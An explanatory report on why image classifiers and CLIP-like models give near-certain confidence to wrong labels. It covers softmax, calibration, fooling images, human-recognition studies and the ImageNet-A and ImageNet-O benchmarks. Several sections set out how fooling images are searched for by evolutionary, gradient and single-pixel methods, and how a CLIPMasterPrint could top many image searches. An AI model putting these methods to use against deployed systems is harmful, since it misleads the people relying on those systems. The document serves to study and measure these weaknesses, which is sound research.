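# Confident misclassification by vision models of images that people find easy

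## What a classifier's confidence measures, and when an image is easy for people

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish", "candle" or "school bus". It also outputs its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people commonly read as the probability that the label is right. Classifiers sometimes give a confidence close to 1 to a label that is plainly wrong. The image may be an ordinary photograph that almost anyone would name correctly at a glance, or it may show no object at all. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced static and patterns that were meaningless to people but that a network labelled as familiar objects with at least 99% confidence. How strange such an error is depends on what confidence measures and on how anyone knows that an image is easy.

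### Images, networks and scores

Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs that people sorted into 1,000 classes. The classes vary in breadth. Many are single dog breeds, while others each cover a whole family of household objects, and there is no class for "none of these". During training, an algorithm repeatedly goes through the photographs and adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) so that the correct class scores higher.

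Until about 2020 the standard design was the convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the image. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. AlexNet, which Nguyen and colleagues tested, is a convolutional network, and so is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many later studies use as their reference model. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches (a common size is 16 by 16 pixels) and lets each patch use information from every other, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first layer on. Classifiers of both designs produce one score per class.

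The scores can take any value, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, the classifier uses the softmax formula. For 1,000 classes with scores z₁ to z₁₀₀₀, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)),

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the 1,000 probabilities add up to one. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability.

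Suppose that 999 classes have a score of 0 and one class has a score of 10. Since exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1, the confidence in that one class is 22,026 / (22,026 + 999), or about 96%. A score of 15 gives about 99.97%. A score of 5 gives only about 13%, because exp(5) is about 148 and the other classes still add 999 to the denominator.

Subtracting 50 from every score, so that the leading class has −40 and the others −50, leaves the confidence at 96%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Confidence therefore compares the listed classes with each other and carries no direct information about whether the image resembles anything the network met in training. Even when a picture shows something that is not on the list, the confidences for the listed classes still add up to 100%.

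Multiplying all the scores by the same factor also has a large effect on confidence. If every score doubles, a lead of 10 becomes a lead of 20 and the confidence rises from 96% to 99.9998%, though the order of the classes has not changed. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem about this effect in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters an outer region and stays there. From that point each score changes at its own constant rate, the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others widens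 without limit, and the confidence approaches 100%. Under a mild condition on the weights, this happens in almost every direction, and dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax step does not prevent it.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires unlimited distances and pixel values are bounded. It does show that nothing in this design lowers confidence on unfamiliar input. By contrast, radial basis function networks, an older design that scores an input by its distance from the training examples, give every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from those examples.

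### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Among 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Researchers check this by sorting a classifier's answers into bands of similar confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of images in each band. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used ECE as its main measure. The following invented figures describe a classifier on 1,000 test images.

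| Confidence | Images | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 95% | none |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5 percentage points, which papers write as 0.035.

The classifier's gap is zero in the last row, but it could still be wrong on every image of one kind. If the test set held exactly 25 photographs of upside-down chairs, those could account for all 25 errors, each made at 95% confidence, while the classifier was right on every other image in that row. A person who gave it a photograph of an upside-down chair would then learn nothing useful about that image from the 95% confidence.

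Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a medical example. Of the patients to whom a calibrated program assigns a 60% risk of cancer, 60% have it, but the group may combine some patients who all have cancer with others of whom only 20% do. They split the total error of predicted probabilities into three parts: calibration loss, which ECE approximates; grouping loss, which comes from cases that share a score but differ in their true chances; and irreducible loss, which comes from cases whose label is itself uncertain. The upturned chairs are an example of pure grouping loss. They also found grouping loss in trained vision networks, most clearly on images unlike the training set.

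Real classifiers are often uncalibrated even on average. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer convolutional network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one from 2016 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the new network was more accurate but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that training rewards a high probability for the correct class, so once a large network labels nearly all its training photographs correctly, it can improve its training result further only by raising its confidence. That extra confidence carries over to new photographs, where it is less justified. They found that network size was strongly associated with this overconfidence but do not claim to have proved a cause.

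### Confidence in a model that answers in words

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in words. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a small component connects an image encoder to a large language model. Because the model has no fixed list of classes, it has no single softmax probability for "goldfish". Researchers measure its confidence in several other ways, which can give different results.

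One measure of confidence is the probability of the answer's tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time. In a multiple-choice question, the researcher can apply softmax to the option letters alone, which makes the model act like a classifier with four classes. The measure is less stable for free-form answers. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) put text-only questions to five open models, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

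A researcher can also ask the model to write down a probability, a method that works with any commercial system. These numbers need not obey the rules of probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that when text-only models rated four mutually exclusive options one by one, the four confidences added up to well over 100%, and to between roughly 198% and 315% when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the ECE of stated confidence for models that see images, using difficult questions about pictures from many academic subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.321, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model, 0.496, mostly from overconfidence. OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image during its reasoning, reached 0.047, although it had an ECE of 0.242 on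 one mathematical test. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the spread between them shows that models that answer in words need not be poorly calibrated.

A low ECE does not show how a model arrives at its stated confidence. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied small models that describe an image, reason about it, answer and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They replaced the description with a different one and changed nothing else. The base model's confidence rating hardly changed in about 40% of cases, and for a version specially trained for calibration the share was 82–90%. The models could still see the image, so they may have based their ratings directly on it. The tests used mathematical problems with diagrams, which is quite different from naming objects, but they cast doubt on whether a written "90%" reflects the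 reasoning that precedes it.

The remaining substitute is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how often its answers agree. If eight of ten answers agree, its confidence is 80%. Agreement is a poor guide when the model repeats one mistake, because a repeated wrong answer scores as high as a repeated right one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found this problem in two families of text-only models answering trivia questions. From here on, the confidence of a vision-language model means either the probability it states or the share of repeated answers that agree.

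### When an image is easy for people

Calling an image easy is an empirical claim, and researchers support it in different ways. The simplest is to show people the image with the list of labels and measure their accuracy. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) estimated that people label about 90% of its deliberately difficult photographs correctly. The figure is rough because these people were the graduate students who worked on the project and had memorised the class list. Even with that preparation, they mislabelled about one image in ten.

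Another test of whether an image is easy is whether viewers agree on its label. Dataset builders often apply this test before any experiment begins, by keeping only the images that several annotators label the same way. This removes mislabelled pictures but also hard ones, as Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) warn in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* A benchmark built by quick consensus therefore tends to hold mostly images that people find easy.

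A stricter test of whether a picture is easy limits how long people see it. Mayo and colleagues used 4,771 photographs from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, for which paid online workers photographed household objects at home. Seven people saw each picture at each of six durations, from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds. All durations but the longest are short enough to allow only one fixation of the eyes. A patterned mask followed each picture immediately to cut off further visual processing, and the viewer then picked one of 50 class names without time pressure. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers chose correctly.

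With 10 seconds to look, viewers in the laboratory were nearly 100% accurate. Online viewers were about 10 points lower, probably because they were more distracted. Results for the shortest flashes are less reliable, since many home monitors show an image meant to last 17 milliseconds for about twice that long. People found the two collections about equally difficult, while classifiers do much worse on ObjectNet. Even so, most networks were wrong more often on the images that people needed longer to recognise. The researchers cropped each picture around a single object, so the method measures recognition of that object and isn't much use for studying how people find an object in a cluttered scene.

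Other work supports the use of brief glimpses. In an online test in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), viewers who had 100 milliseconds reached 92% of their accuracy at 2 seconds. *What takes the brain so long* (2020) reports that people recognise whole objects after about 50 milliseconds but need far longer for tiny image fragments. Success at a glance is still a demanding standard, because an image can fail it even if everybody gets it right with a little more time. To tell such images from ones that stay hard, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) showed the same viewers the same pictures first briefly and then without a time limit. A weakness of this design is that viewers may remember a picture from the first round.

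### Three situations

Confident errors fall into three situations that call for different judgements. In the simplest, the image clearly shows an object whose class is among the classifier's labels, but the classifier gives a different label. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 such photographs, using 200 classes chosen so that confusing one with another would be a glaring mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a more serious error than confusing Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Accuracy is the right measure here because the correct label was available to the classifier.

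In other cases the image shows no object from the list, either because it is static or because it shows a real object whose class is missing. For a companion set, ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 2,000 pictures of the second kind, including one of a Tyrannosaurus, though the only similar class on the list is triceratops. Every available label is wrong, so the only sensible output is low confidence. A person who had to choose from the same 1,000 names might well pick "triceratops" too, but a person can also decline to answer, which a softmax classifier can do only by spreading its probability thinly across the classes.

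Finally, people also disagree about some images, such as a blurred shape, an object mostly hidden behind another, or a photograph containing two objects from the label list. A network's error on such an image is weak evidence of a gap between networks and people, and a confidence of 60% may be exactly right because the label itself is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to keep such images out of their dataset by dropping overlapping classes such as "bee" and "honeycomb" and checking by hand that each photograph fitted only one class.

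This report covers unaltered photographs and visibly peculiar pictures. It leaves out adversarial examples in the original sense, which are images given a change too small for people to notice, computed to cause an error. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that such a change can switch a network's label altogether; in the example that Nguyen and colleagues repeat, the label changes from lion to library.

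## Static and patterns that networks label with near certainty

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that a network would place in a chosen class with high confidence. They started from random noise or a simple pattern, whereas the lion mislabelled as a library started as a photograph that the network labelled correctly. The researchers had hoped that people would recognise the results too, but mostly people could not. They called these pictures "fooling images", meaning images made to receive a high-confidence label for an object that people do not see in them.

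### How the search works

The researchers used two trained networks. One was a copy of AlexNet that mislabeled 42.6% of ImageNet's test photographs. The other was LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. Its training images came from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 scanned digits, and it mislabeled 0.94% of the test digits.

The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps those that score best. This one, MAP-Elites, stores the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks a stored image at random, alters it at random and runs the result through the network, which returns a confidence for each class. The new image replaces the stored one for every class in which it gets a higher confidence. Because one image can replace several at once, the final images for three kinds of lizard often look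 alike. The program needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

The look of the images depends on how the program represents them. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers. An ImageNet image has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers. These start as random noise. Each number initially has a 10% chance of changing in a step, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations (rounds of the search). Because the pixels change independently, the images look like television static.

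The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The program alters the CPPN rather than individual pixels, so a single change can affect the whole picture. Feeding the horizontal position through a bell-shaped curve makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and feeding the vertical position through a sine wave produces repeating bands. The CPPNs start very simple and gain parts over time.

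A CPPN can also produce recognisable images. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred CPPN images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and some had come to resemble familiar objects. AlexNet's top label for such a picture was often related to the name its breeders had given it. The encoding therefore does not explain why the search against AlexNet ended in meaningless patterns.

Nguyen and colleagues also produced fooling images by gradient ascent, which does require the network's weights. The program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the confidence for the chosen class, shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises that confidence, and repeats. The researchers started from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little noise and stopped when the confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. When the program also pulled the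 pixel values back towards the average at every step, fragments of the objects became easier to make out and the average confidence fell slightly to 98.6%.

### What the search found

For each of the ten digits, every run of the search produced static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence within 50 generations. The CPPN patterns reached that level after a few generations. They were no more readable as digits than the static, although patterns labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars and those labelled 2 often had a horizontal bar near the bottom.

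A small training set might explain LeNet's errors, so the researchers repeated the experiment with AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs. Static was much less effective on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. The CPPN patterns reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations.

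AlexNet was typically less confident about real photographs than about these patterns. Its median confidence was 60.3% across ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, with a median of 86.7% for those it labelled correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. Someone who saw only the confidence score would have taken a typical pattern for a correctly recognised photograph.

Many patterns contain visible features of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. The search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, and a picture can have those without having the shape of the object. Many patterns also repeat one element, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little. Real photographs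 rarely contain such repetition, such as many pairs of fox ears, so the researchers concluded that the network had learned small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects.

The search had most trouble with cats and dogs, which account for many of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The network may have learned these animals more thoroughly because so many of its training photographs show them. Alternatively, an image that resembles a Japanese spaniel may also raise the scores of other small dogs, so the softmax step rarely gives any single breed high confidence.

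These images show that a simple program can find regions of image space where a network is highly confident. Because all of the images came from a search for high confidence, they do not show how often a network would be confident about randomly chosen static.

### Transfer, combined networks and retraining

Many fooling images made against one network also fool a second, so they don't depend only on accidents in the first network's weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training two copies of the same ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights, and producing 1,000 patterns against each. On average the other copy gave the same top label to 64.4% of the patterns, but both copies had confidence of 99% or more on only 6.1%. Networks of different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network, to 20.7% of the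 patterns produced against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet on 17.3% of those produced against AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would produce agreement on about 0.1%, so the networks must have learned many of the same features.

Averaging the outputs of several networks helps somewhat. The researchers ran the search against the mean confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 classes had an image that scored 90% or more, and the median confidence was 65.2%. CaffeNet is only a slight variation on AlexNet, so this was not a test against three very different networks.

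Training on fooling images did not make networks that classify digits harder to fool. The researchers put patterns that had fooled a network into a new "fooling image" class, trained a new network on the enlarged set and ran the search again. They repeated this until they had a series of 15 networks, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The networks' median confidence in new fooling images rose and fell between 72.5% and nearly 100%, and was 99.15% for the fifteenth network.

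On ImageNet, the researchers retrained the network once with 9,000 patterns added, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has. The median confidence that a new search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same. When they then gave the retrained network 70 recognisable Picbreeder images, it placed 45 of them in the fooling class. It had apparently learned what CPPN images look like, and these are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retraining protects against one way of making images, but the result does not establish that the network would have low confidence on other kinds of meaningless pictures.

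### Why confidence stays high far from the training images

Nguyen and colleagues favour an explanation based on what a classifier learns. A discriminative model learns p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X. To do so, it divides the space of all possible images into one region per class, and nothing in its training limits a region to images near that class's photographs. The region for "starfish" has to contain the starfish photographs and exclude those of other classes, but it can also include a vast number of images that no camera would produce. An image far from the region's boundaries can receive very high confidence without being near any training photograph.

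A generative model would also learn p(X), how likely the image is, and could lower its confidence in a label when the image is very unlikely. In 2014 such models did not work well on datasets the size of ImageNet, so the researchers could not test the idea. Hein and colleagues later pointed to reports that generative models can also assign a high probability to inputs unlike their training data, so learning p(X) would not necessarily solve the problem.

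Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% along almost any straight line away from the origin, which gives part of this picture a mathematical basis. The proof starts from the regions in which the network is linear. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A line that leaves a region therefore cannot return to it, because the segment between the two visits would have to lie in the region as well. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually reach one that it never leaves.

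Inside that last region, the score of each class l at the point αx, where α is the distance along the line, is α·sₗ + aₗ. The slope sₗ and the constant aₗ no longer change. If k is the class with the steepest slope, its confidence is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(sₖ − sₗ) + aₗ − aₖ)),

where the sum runs over all the other classes. Every difference sₖ − sₗ is positive, so each term of the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, and the confidence approaches 1. With 1,000 classes, equal constants and a lead that grows by half a point per unit of distance, the confidence is 13% at distance 10 and 99.97% at distance 30. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the steepest slope, which happens along almost no line as long as no two classes have identical weights in the region.

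To see whether the effect matters for real images, whose pixel values have a maximum, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then cut all pixel values back to the permitted range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%, depending on which of four training sets was used. The CIFAR-10 network also had an average confidence of 82.5% on smoothed noise that had not been optimised to fool it, so small networks of this kind can make confident errors on static even without a search for such images.

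Hein and colleagues also tried a training method that shows the network noise images, searches near each one for the image the network labels most confidently, and penalises confidence on that image. On noise optimised to raise confidence, the CIFAR-10 network's average fell from 100% to 11.2%, close to the 10% minimum possible with ten classes. The network labelled its normal test photographs as accurately as before. But the training did not make it less confident on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of object. Its average confidence on those was 76.4% with and without the training. Networks trained this way also still reached 99.9% confidence when the researchers multiplied the pixel values by a large enough factor, as the theorem implies.

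*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one specially constructed class to a network keeps its confidence from becoming arbitrarily high on inputs far from the training data. In ReLU networks, the added class outweighs all the original ones at a great enough distance from that data. A fooling image with ordinary pixel values may not be far enough away for this guarantee to apply.

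### Whether people can guess the labels

Nguyen and colleagues called some of their images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but did not test people on them. Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran such tests in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. For each experiment, they recruited about 200 people online, told them that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess the answers. The first three experiments used 48 of the CPPN patterns that had fooled AlexNet.

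When people chose between the machine's label and a random label from the same set, they picked the machine's 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They preferred the machine's label for 45 of the 48 images. Colour alone might produce this result, since a person would sooner call a round golden blob a bagel than a pinwheel. So in the next experiment people chose between AlexNet's top two labels, for example "bagel" and "pretzel", and 91% of them still chose the top label more often than chance. In a harder version, people saw all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them matched the machine more often than chance. The figure was 90% when the instructions asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

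Zhou and Firestone also tested people on eight of the static images. For each label, people saw five photographs of the class and picked the static image that fitted it best. For all eight labels, they picked the image that the network had given that label more often than chance. Many of these images have a small, faint shape near the centre.

Zhou and Firestone argue from this that such errors are less alien than they look. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog but does not appear to be one, whereas a classifier has to choose a label from its list and cannot report a mere resemblance. They grant that their participants probably did not recognise the images spontaneously and needed the list of labels to find the likeness. The journal version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) is also more careful than the preprint. It concludes that fooling images do not challenge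 the similarity between people and networks as simply as they seem to, and adds that there may be other reasons to doubt that similarity.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and objected to Zhou and Firestone's measure of agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser matches the machine once on average, so a participant who matched it twice counted as agreeing with it, just like one who matched it 48 times. Half of those with exactly one match also counted. By this method, 45% of participants guessing at random would have agreed with the machine. On average, people chose the machine's label for only about 10% of images, against 2% for guessing. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on even half of the images.

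Agreement between people and the network also varied widely from image to image. A pattern that the network labelled "chainlink fence" does look like one, and most people chose that label. But on 21 of the 48 images agreement was at or below chance, and for three quarters of the images the label that people chose most often differed from the network's.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments to find out what the remaining agreement depended on. They showed people ten of the patterns, with four labels for each. When the other three labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked alternatives that shared visible features with the image, the figure fell to 28.5%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. For an orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The researchers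 had chosen these alternatives by eye to make the test hard. The network had the same options, though, since all of them are ImageNet classes, and it had been more than 99% confident in each of its ten labels.

Dujmović and colleagues also compared different patterns for the same class. The 2014 experiments had produced five for each class, and a separate group of people picked the one that looked most like it and the one that looked least like it. People's agreement with the network was well above chance for the best likenesses and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. Agreement was no better than chance for static that had fooled a digit network, or for new static that the researchers made by following the gradients of AlexNet and of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. In the test of the new static, people chose one of three images for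 each label, and no image was chosen correctly more often than chance.

Their final experiment used 20 images to which at least nine of ten different networks gave the same label with high confidence. If people and networks relied on the same features, people should tend to choose the networks' label for these images. When the options were closely competing labels, people chose the networks' label less often than they would have by chance. They agreed with each other more than with the networks.

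The two teams' results are more compatible than their conclusions. Zhou and Firestone show that many patterns contain features that people can see and connect with the network's label. The reanalysis shows that these features usually suit several labels, so people spread their choices widely. If the share of people choosing a label is treated as a probability, the network's label gets about 10% on average among 48 options, whereas AlexNet gave it more than 99% among 1,000. People can often see the resemblance that drives the network's label, but they don't share its certainty. Gradient-made static has no visible resemblance to its label.

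Some researchers compare fooling images to the optical illusions that mislead people. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) rejects that comparison for adversarial images in general. People make errors on illusions and on hard or ambiguous pictures, but the paper argues that these differ from adversarial images, and that nobody has found an image that is adversarial for people in the sense used in machine learning.

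The features behind the labels could still be real regularities that people do not use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether networks' verdicts on adversarial images are "bugs" or "features", and describes an experiment in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, ordinary photographs well. The features they learned from the altered images therefore carried real information about the classes. The experiment used small changes to photographs, so it only suggests that the same might be true of static.

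### Fooling images for CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on pairs of images and captions and has no fixed list of classes. One part turns an image into a vector (a long list of numbers), another does the same for a text, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well they match. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the image and text are unrelated. In practice, even a good caption scores only about 0.3. Image vectors and text vectors lie in separate areas of the space, which researchers call the modality gap.

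Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, reasoned that if no real photograph can score very high in similarity to its caption, an artificial image might score higher. They looked for a single image that would match many captions better than the real pictures did. Their program raised the image's similarity to whichever caption it currently matched worst, so that no caption was neglected. They searched by gradient ascent from noise and by an evolutionary method that needs only CLIP's outputs. In a third version they started from a real picture and changed no pixel value by more than 15 out of 255, which produced an image that still looks like a picture but has odd textures.

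Ten famous paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles, while a single image that gradient ascent produced from noise scored 0.54 or 0.55 for every title. The researchers also optimized one image for 25 ImageNet classes, and it scored higher for those class names than 99.92% of the test photographs that belonged to the classes. It outscored, on average, 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, partly because many ImageNet classes are closely related. Two later models of the same type, BLIP and SigLIP, had the same weakness.

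These scores are similarities, not probabilities. Someone who uses CLIP as a classifier applies softmax to the similarities between one image and several labels. An image that fits ten titles almost equally well would have its probability split among them, so it would not get a confident label. The danger is to image search, which ranks many pictures against one caption. Freiberger and colleagues point out that a single such picture in a database could become the top result for a wide range of searches.

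Moving the image and text embeddings closer together, to narrow the modality gap, made the existing images nearly ineffective. The one that had outscored 99.92% of the photographs now outscored 3.2%. But when the researchers repeated their search on the modified model, the new image outscored 63.2%. The attack became harder but still worked, which supports the idea that the modality gap is part of the cause.

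### Vision transformers and later models

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 experiments in *SPOOF*, running both evolutionary searches against AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020. They first kept the original number of queries (images passed through the network), then allowed 50,000 per class. They also added a much simpler method of their own, which they called SPOOF too. It starts with a black image and repeatedly sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random level, keeping the change if the confidence for the chosen class rises.

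| Median confidence over 1,000 classes | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN patterns, 2,000 queries per class | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN patterns, 50,000 queries | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Static, 8,000 queries | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Static, 50,000 queries | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 queries | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet figures for the original settings are close to those of 2014, so the early result holds up. With about six times as many queries, static reached a median confidence of 99.9% on AlexNet. The low median of 2014, which had made static seem a weak way to fool an ImageNet network, reflected how long the search ran more than any resistance in the network.

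ViT-B/16, the newest of the three designs, was the easiest to fool with static. At the original setting its median confidence was already 95.1%, and static could be made to produce any of the 1,000 labels. A vision transformer is not piecewise linear, because its attention step multiplies quantities that all depend on the image, so the theorem about ReLU networks does not cover it. High confidence on static is therefore not limited to the networks that the theorem covers.

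The images SPOOF used to fool ResNet-50 had only about 1.25% of their pixels switched on, roughly 630 in an image of 224 by 224, and the rest were black. SPOOF's failures on some classes, which the medians don't reflect, lowered its mean confidence to 75.4% for AlexNet and 79.5% for ResNet-50. Its mean for ViT-B/16 was 99.4%.

Gupta and colleagues also retrained each network with an extra class of 10,000 fooling images, but this helped little. With three times as many queries, SPOOF again reached a median confidence of 97% or more on all three networks. CPPN patterns reached 84.0% on the retrained AlexNet, compared with 11.7% after Nguyen and colleagues' retraining in 2014. The difference is probably because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, while Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network. Only ResNet-50 improved much, and only against static, where the median fell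 from 79.5% to 2.6%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that retraining the final layer is not enough, but weaker evidence about full retraining.

None of these experiments tested a model that answers in words. ViT-B/16 is a standard classifier several years old, and CLIP and its relatives output a similarity score. A current vision-language model can reply that a picture shows coloured static, which no ImageNet classifier can do. These experiments do not show whether a search could still find static that such a model confidently calls a robin.

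## Ordinary photographs chosen because a classifier gets them wrong

Classifiers make glaring mistakes on ordinary photographs from the web, as well as on fooling images that a program made to raise a confidence score. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong, and called them "natural adversarial examples". A plainer name is natural hard examples, meaning unaltered photographs that people label easily and a classifier gets wrong. The set shows what these errors look like, but the way the researchers chose the photographs also affects what a score on it means.

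### Filtering photographs against ResNet-50

Adversarial filtering means building a test set from only the images that a chosen model gets wrong. For the dragonfly class, one of 200 in ImageNet-A, the researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs that users of iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations, had labelled as dragonflies. They ran ten crops of each photograph through two ResNet-50 networks, one with only its usual ImageNet training and the other trained further on the 200 classes alone. They deleted a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 photographs, about 11%.

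Some mistakes, such as confusions between Persian cats and lynxes, were much more common than others, so the researchers kept at most 15 photographs for each combination of true class and wrong label. That left 1,452 dragonfly photographs, covering at least 97 different wrong labels. Graduate students then chose 80 clear photographs from these, and could have kept hundreds more with more time. Applying the same steps to all 200 classes, with Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo as further sources, produced 7,500 photographs.

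Only about one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly photographs reached the final set, so a score on ImageNet-A does not measure how often a classifier fails on dragonflies in general.

ImageNet-A's filter requires low confidence in the right class but sets no minimum confidence for the wrong one, so some of its photographs produce errors that aren't confident. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from the dataset using ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50. The model labelled a stingray as a volcano with 87.8% confidence and a lynx on a wooden bridge as a park bench with 72.8%, but a garter snake as a stone wall with only 32.2%.

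To build the companion set, ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the usual 1,000 classes from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection. From the remaining photographs, they kept only those that ResNet-50 assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, and then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand.

### Accuracy on the two sets

Standard classifiers are usually right at least 90% of the time on ordinary test photographs from the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained from scratch was right on 2.17% of images, AlexNet on 1.77%, and DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, on 2.16%. Guessing would give 0.5%. The researchers roughly estimated that people would get about 90% right.

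ImageNet-O tests whether a classifier is less confident on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones. The researchers mixed its 2,000 unfamiliar photographs with ordinary test images and sorted them all from lowest to highest confidence. The score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 100% if every unfamiliar photograph comes first and 16.67% if the order is random, because one image in six is unfamiliar. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, DenseNet-121 16.1% and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 16.6%, all slightly worse than random. Three other ways of detecting unfamiliar images were not substantially better than using confidence.

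Hendrycks and colleagues then tried to raise the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, mostly with data augmentation, which alters the training photographs to add variety. The best method pasted parts of one photograph into another and reached 7.3% accuracy. Training on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, which is meant to make a network rely less on texture, added 0.13 points. Adversarial training, which is meant to protect a network against tiny pixel changes, lowered accuracy to 1.68%.

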